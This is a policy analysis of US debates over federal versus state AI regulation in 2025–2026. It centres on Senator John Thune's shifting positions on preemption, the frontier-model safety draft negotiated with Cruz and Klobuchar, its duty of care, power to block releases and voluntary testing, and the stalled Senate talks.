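The single-market argument is stronger for some rules than for others. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so fifty different rules on training would make little sense. An election deepfake law governs what people do in one state's campaigns, and other states can have different laws without much trouble. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate* warns that California's rules could become the national standard in practice, because most AI companies are based there. Companies would then have something close to a single rule, and the objection would be about democracy more than cost, since South Dakotans do not elect California's legislature.

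The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that House members of both parties released in June 2026, makes roughly this distinction. For three years, it would override state laws on developing AI models but leave alone those on using them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

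Many people who opposed the moratorium accept that a national rule would be better. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that wants stronger safety rules, said in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that "A federal standard is better than a 50-state patchwork". These opponents object that if a single market needs a single rule, the states should give way once that rule exists, but the moratorium would have made them give way before there was one.

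"Nothing" is slightly too strong, because general laws against fraud and discrimination would still have applied in some form, and Congress had already banned distributing AI-generated sexual images without consent. But most state laws written specifically for AI would have had no federal replacement.

Defenders of a moratorium reply that it would give Congress time to act. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) argues that it would keep the law consistent while Congress worked out a national framework. This is a reasonable answer if Congress uses the time. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", and listed bills on privacy and deepfakes that it had failed to pass. Thune's AI legislation had not passed either. A moratorium might even make a federal law less likely, because companies want one largely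 to escape state laws, and a moratorium would let them do that without it.

Congress could instead set minimum protections and let the states go further, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, recommends. States could then protect people when Congress was slow to act, but companies would not get the single rule they want. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the June 2026 draft because it would turn a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". The choice depends on whether one expects Congress to keep its rules up to date. Thune's view that AI law will need repeated adjustment gives the states' defenders a good argument, unless he can explain why Congress would adjust its rules faster than the states.

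### What Thune's own statements support

Thune supported a federal standard in his 2023 speech, where he asked for a "nationwide approach in Congress" that included safeguards for the riskiest uses. His bill contained such safeguards. He did not mention state laws in the speech, so we can't tell from it whether he wanted to override them. In June 2025 he supported at least a period of preemption without a federal standard, since he defended the moratorium and only hoped that Congress would legislate later. His remarks about the defence bill were mainly about votes, so they don't show whether he favoured either approach.

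By September 2026, when Trump was claiming sole authority over AI, Thune was saying that "Congress has a job to do", Kight and colleagues report. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from the same month that would pair preemption with a duty of care for AI companies.

The simplest explanation of all this is that Thune wants a federal standard and was willing, in 2025, to block state rules before one existed. Blackburn wants federal rules too, so they disagreed mostly about which should come first. Congress's record on technology bills, including Thune's own, supports her view that the federal rules should.

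## Guardrails for the most advanced models: Thune's position in 2026

By September 2026 Thune was negotiating draft federal rules based on what a frontier model can do, before anyone has chosen a use for it. His 2023 bill had based its rules only on what people use an AI system for, such as running a power grid.

A rule based on what a model can do would cover one that can help a novice make a pathogen, even if its developer sells it as an office assistant. The rule would have to apply before release, because misuse could start on the first day. The duty to comply would fall on the developer, since the model would have no deployer yet.

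Worry about such models spread quickly in Washington that month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and said that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Reuters). Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

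### What Thune said

Thune answered on 14 September, his first day back after a five-week break. "Congress has a job to do," he told reporters. When they asked whether AI was an existential threat to humanity, he said there were "some potential consequential risks associated with AI". He said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." But he also complained that some people always start a "worst-case-scenario-type conversation", Kight and colleagues report.

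In his published remarks, Thune neither said that AI could end humanity nor ruled it out, and he did not say which risks he had in mind. Cruz was more specific, writing on X that the three senators' bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A senator can want rules against an AI-assisted biological attack and still think Coxon's fear is overblown, so we can't infer from Thune's support for guardrails whether he shares that fear.

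He also repeated that the country was in a race with China, and he told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without in any way harming" America's ability to stay ahead. This is hard to accept as stated, because a company loses two months if the government holds back its model for that long. Thune could more easily defend a weaker claim, that the harm would be small because the rules would cover few models, and that it would be worth accepting.

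On 15 September Thune said the bill he was writing with Klobuchar was the "right approach", but that he would have to see "if it gets any traction". Aides said the new bill built on the pair's earlier one, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

His language was firmer on 23 September. "I do think that the threats are real," he told Kight in an interview at his Capitol office. He wanted "some sort of a plan and some guardrails", which he thought his bill provided, though he added that some people were "doing a lot of fear mongering". He also said that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, had called him to discuss AI safety before making a new warning public, and that they had talked about the bill. It is not known whether the call changed Thune's mind.

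### The draft he negotiated with Cruz and Klobuchar

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) gave the first detailed account of the draft on 11 September, based on conversations with Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The senators had published no text, as Stan noted three days later, and every term was still under negotiation.

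| Term | As reported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks" | Rozen, 11 September |
| Power to block | The government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court | Rozen, 11 September |
| Preemption | States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models | Rozen, 11 September |
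| Proof and audits | The commerce secretary could ask for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products | Rozen, 14 September |
| Reporting | Companies would report serious risks in frontier models and plan how to deal with them | Kight, 23 September |

The bill would apply only to the most capable models, and Rozen named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. None of the reports says which senator wanted which term, and Thune's spokesperson declined to comment on the negotiations. Thune endorsed the bill as a whole several times, but in his published remarks he did not specifically defend the power to block, so there is no good basis for calling it his idea.

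A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. What it requires depends on the meaning of "reasonable", and Rozen could not establish how the negotiators would define that word. For example, a company might find in testing that its model helps with pathogens, and add a filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests. If a terrorist's request then got past the filter, the company may have done as much as any of its competitors, or it may have released a model that it should have held back. The draft, as reported, did not settle how to judge such a case.

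The preemption was much narrower than the moratorium Thune had defended in 2025. One aide gave nuclear and biological weapons as examples of the risks it would cover. If those are typical, South Dakota could keep enforcing its election deepfake law. The states would also give way to an actual federal rule, which Blackburn had asked for.

### Testing and rulemaking

Thune told Kight that Democrats had two main objections to the draft. They wanted to require pre-deployment testing, which the draft made voluntary for companies, and Cantwell wanted the Commerce Department to have the power to write binding rules on AI.

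The small group writing the bill disagreed about testing. Klobuchar said in a statement on 11 September that an agreement should include "requiring developers to work with government experts to verify and test models". Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could be used in cyberattacks or to make biological or nuclear weapons.

The best argument for voluntary testing is that if tests were required, a shortage of government testers could delay every release. Thune's office made this bottleneck argument against licensing in 2023. Hawley has said the administration already does some testing informally, so a voluntary scheme would have existing work to build on.

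But if testing is voluntary, the companies that most need it have the most reason to decline. Testing takes time, so a developer that volunteers may reach the market after rivals that don't. Voluntary testing would also weaken the government's power to block a model, because the government can only use that power if it knows the model is dangerous. The draft partly addresses this by requiring companies to report serious risks and allowing the secretary to send auditors. However, the secretary would need some reason to send them, and the first warning would often have to come from the company itself. Congress could instead require the tests and let a company release its model if the government had not objected by a set deadline. That would address most of the concern about delay, provided the deadline was realistic.

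Thune objected that rulemaking authority could give the executive branch too much power. But his own 2023 bill would have required the Commerce Department to write binding testing standards for companies, which is rulemaking authority, even if only for a short list of uses. That makes his objection difficult to hold as a general principle.

Thune could fairly reply that the 2026 draft combines more powers than the 2023 bill did. With rulemaking authority added to the new draft, one department might define what is unsafe, decide that a model meets the definition and stop its release. The department's secretary answers to the president, and Trump was then claiming sole authority over AI. Thune had already raised this worry in 2023, when he objected that Biden's order let agencies regulate too widely.

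The secretary would still have discretion without rulemaking authority, though. A secretary who can block "unsafe" models without publishing a definition of the word may have more power over a company than one who must follow a written rule. Companies would learn what counted as unsafe only when the first model was blocked, and a judge hearing the appeal would have little basis for reviewing the decision. Congress could restrain the executive most by writing the definition into law. But Thune doubts that lawmakers can tell which policies will last, and a definition of dangerous abilities could soon be out of date. His objection is a good reason to limit what the department may make rules about, but a weaker reason to deny it rulemaking authority altogether.

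### Whether a power to block is still a light touch

Kight and colleagues report that on 14 September Thune still urged a "light touch" while describing the risks as consequential. But the draft he was negotiating would let the government stop a company from releasing its main product. His 2023 bill had withheld that power, and the Future of Life Institute had asked Congress to add it.

The case for still calling this a light touch starts with how few companies the draft would affect. A start-up that builds a lending tool or a chatbot on someone else's model would have no new duties. Frontier developers would not have to wait for permission to release a model, and they could sue if the government blocked a release. If a frontier model can do more damage than a faulty hiring system, the rule would also follow the level of risk more closely than the 2023 bill did.

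The case against it is that companies may not behave as the law assumes. Suppose a developer has spent a billion dollars on a model and plans to release it in March. It could release the model without asking, but a block would be ruinous, so in January it asks the Commerce Department whether there is a problem. The department says it can't answer until it has run some tests. The developer waits, so in practice it needs a licence that no law requires.

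Something like this may already be happening without a statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote in December that a new bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Their newsletter favours strong AI laws, but their judgement suggests how easily informal oversight can become a requirement to get permission.

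Both arguments depend on details the negotiators had not settled. If the government had to show a judge strong evidence of danger before a block took effect, few developers would feel they had to ask for approval first. They would be much more cautious if the secretary could block a model at once and the order stayed in force through a year of appeals. The first version could fairly be called "light touch", while the second would be close to the licensing that Thune has opposed since 2023, applied to a handful of companies.

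### Thune among the other positions

Trump said publicly that Congress did not need to act because the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Thune wanted a law, though he played down the disagreement. He told Kight that he had spoken privately with Trump, who was "not really dug in" against guardrails and was partly reacting to "paranoia and noise". Thune understood that Trump preferred to let companies work out how to secure their systems, rather than have Congress or the administration do it for them.

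Thune needed Trump's signature, so he had an interest in describing the president as open to persuasion. Later events partly support that description. On 3 December, Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines under a "nonbinding accord", as *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls it, quoting Semafor. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and reviews by their boards. Trump did come to accept some guardrails, of the kind Thune said he preferred. The accord doesn't show that Trump would sign a law, however, and the next president could abandon it, a weakness Thune saw in executive orders in 2023.

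Cantwell wanted more regulation than Thune on nearly every point. She opposed a light-touch approach, called for independent testing, and rejected preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

A bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate dangers including loss of control. Hawley said he wanted to put "a little more process" around what the administration was already doing. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two pressed congressional leaders for a vote.

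Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went furthest. That month, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason. In calling for guardrails, Thune assumes that companies will keep building more capable models.

Thune was one of the Republican leaders more willing to regulate AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that AI companies "can self-regulate", although on 14 September he had conceded that Congress might need to do something.

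### The stalled talks

The talks lost momentum within days. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go, though it was still the AI safety bill most likely to advance that year. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, said on 15 September that he did not see a solution reaching a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

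They also had little time, because the House planned to meet for only one week before the election and the Senate for three. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, said that passing an AI bill before the election "would be impossible", and that it probably would be afterward too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the Commerce Committee would not act before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," said Cruz, who blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement. He had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on children's safety.

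Thune controlled the Senate's agenda throughout but did not bring a bill to the floor. He needed 60 votes, and therefore Democrats, so he and Klobuchar were looking for Democratic co-sponsors before introducing anything. But he could have compromised on the two points he said Democrats were holding out for. Mandatory testing might have won Democratic votes at the risk of losing Republican ones, and with Trump publicly opposed, Thune may have judged that his own party would not follow him.

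### The election and his next role

Republicans lost their majorities in the House and the Senate in the midterm elections on 3 November (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senate Republicans re-elected Thune as their leader the following week, so he will become minority leader in January 2027. He promised more days, longer hours and more votes before then, saying, "We are going to finish this legislative session strong" (Political Wire, 2026, *John Thune Vows to Maximize Lame Duck Push*). The quoted remarks did not mention AI.

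Thune's bill was not among the three serious frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues counted on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft Thune had been negotiating would also allow blocking, but it would override stronger state laws, which none of the three would do. One of the three is Democrat Lori Trahan's revised version of a House bill she introduced with Republican Jay Obernolte, which still included preemption in September.

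The Democrats competing to succeed Thune as majority leader were under pressure to go further than he had. Hickenlooper, who had co-sponsored the 2023 bill, wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland on 19 November that the next leader needed a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". He asked for outside evaluation of AI models and for the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). In his reply, Van Hollen promised mandatory independent evaluation, one of the two points on which Thune's talks had stalled.

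Thune will lose control of the agenda in January, but his party will keep enough votes to stop most bills. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. Even with all of them in favour, an AI bill would need at least four Republican votes to end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which in a full Senate means 67 votes, including at least 11 Republicans. Democrats who want a law on frontier models will therefore probably have to bargain with Thune or senators he leads, and preemption is an obvious thing for Republicans to ask for in return.
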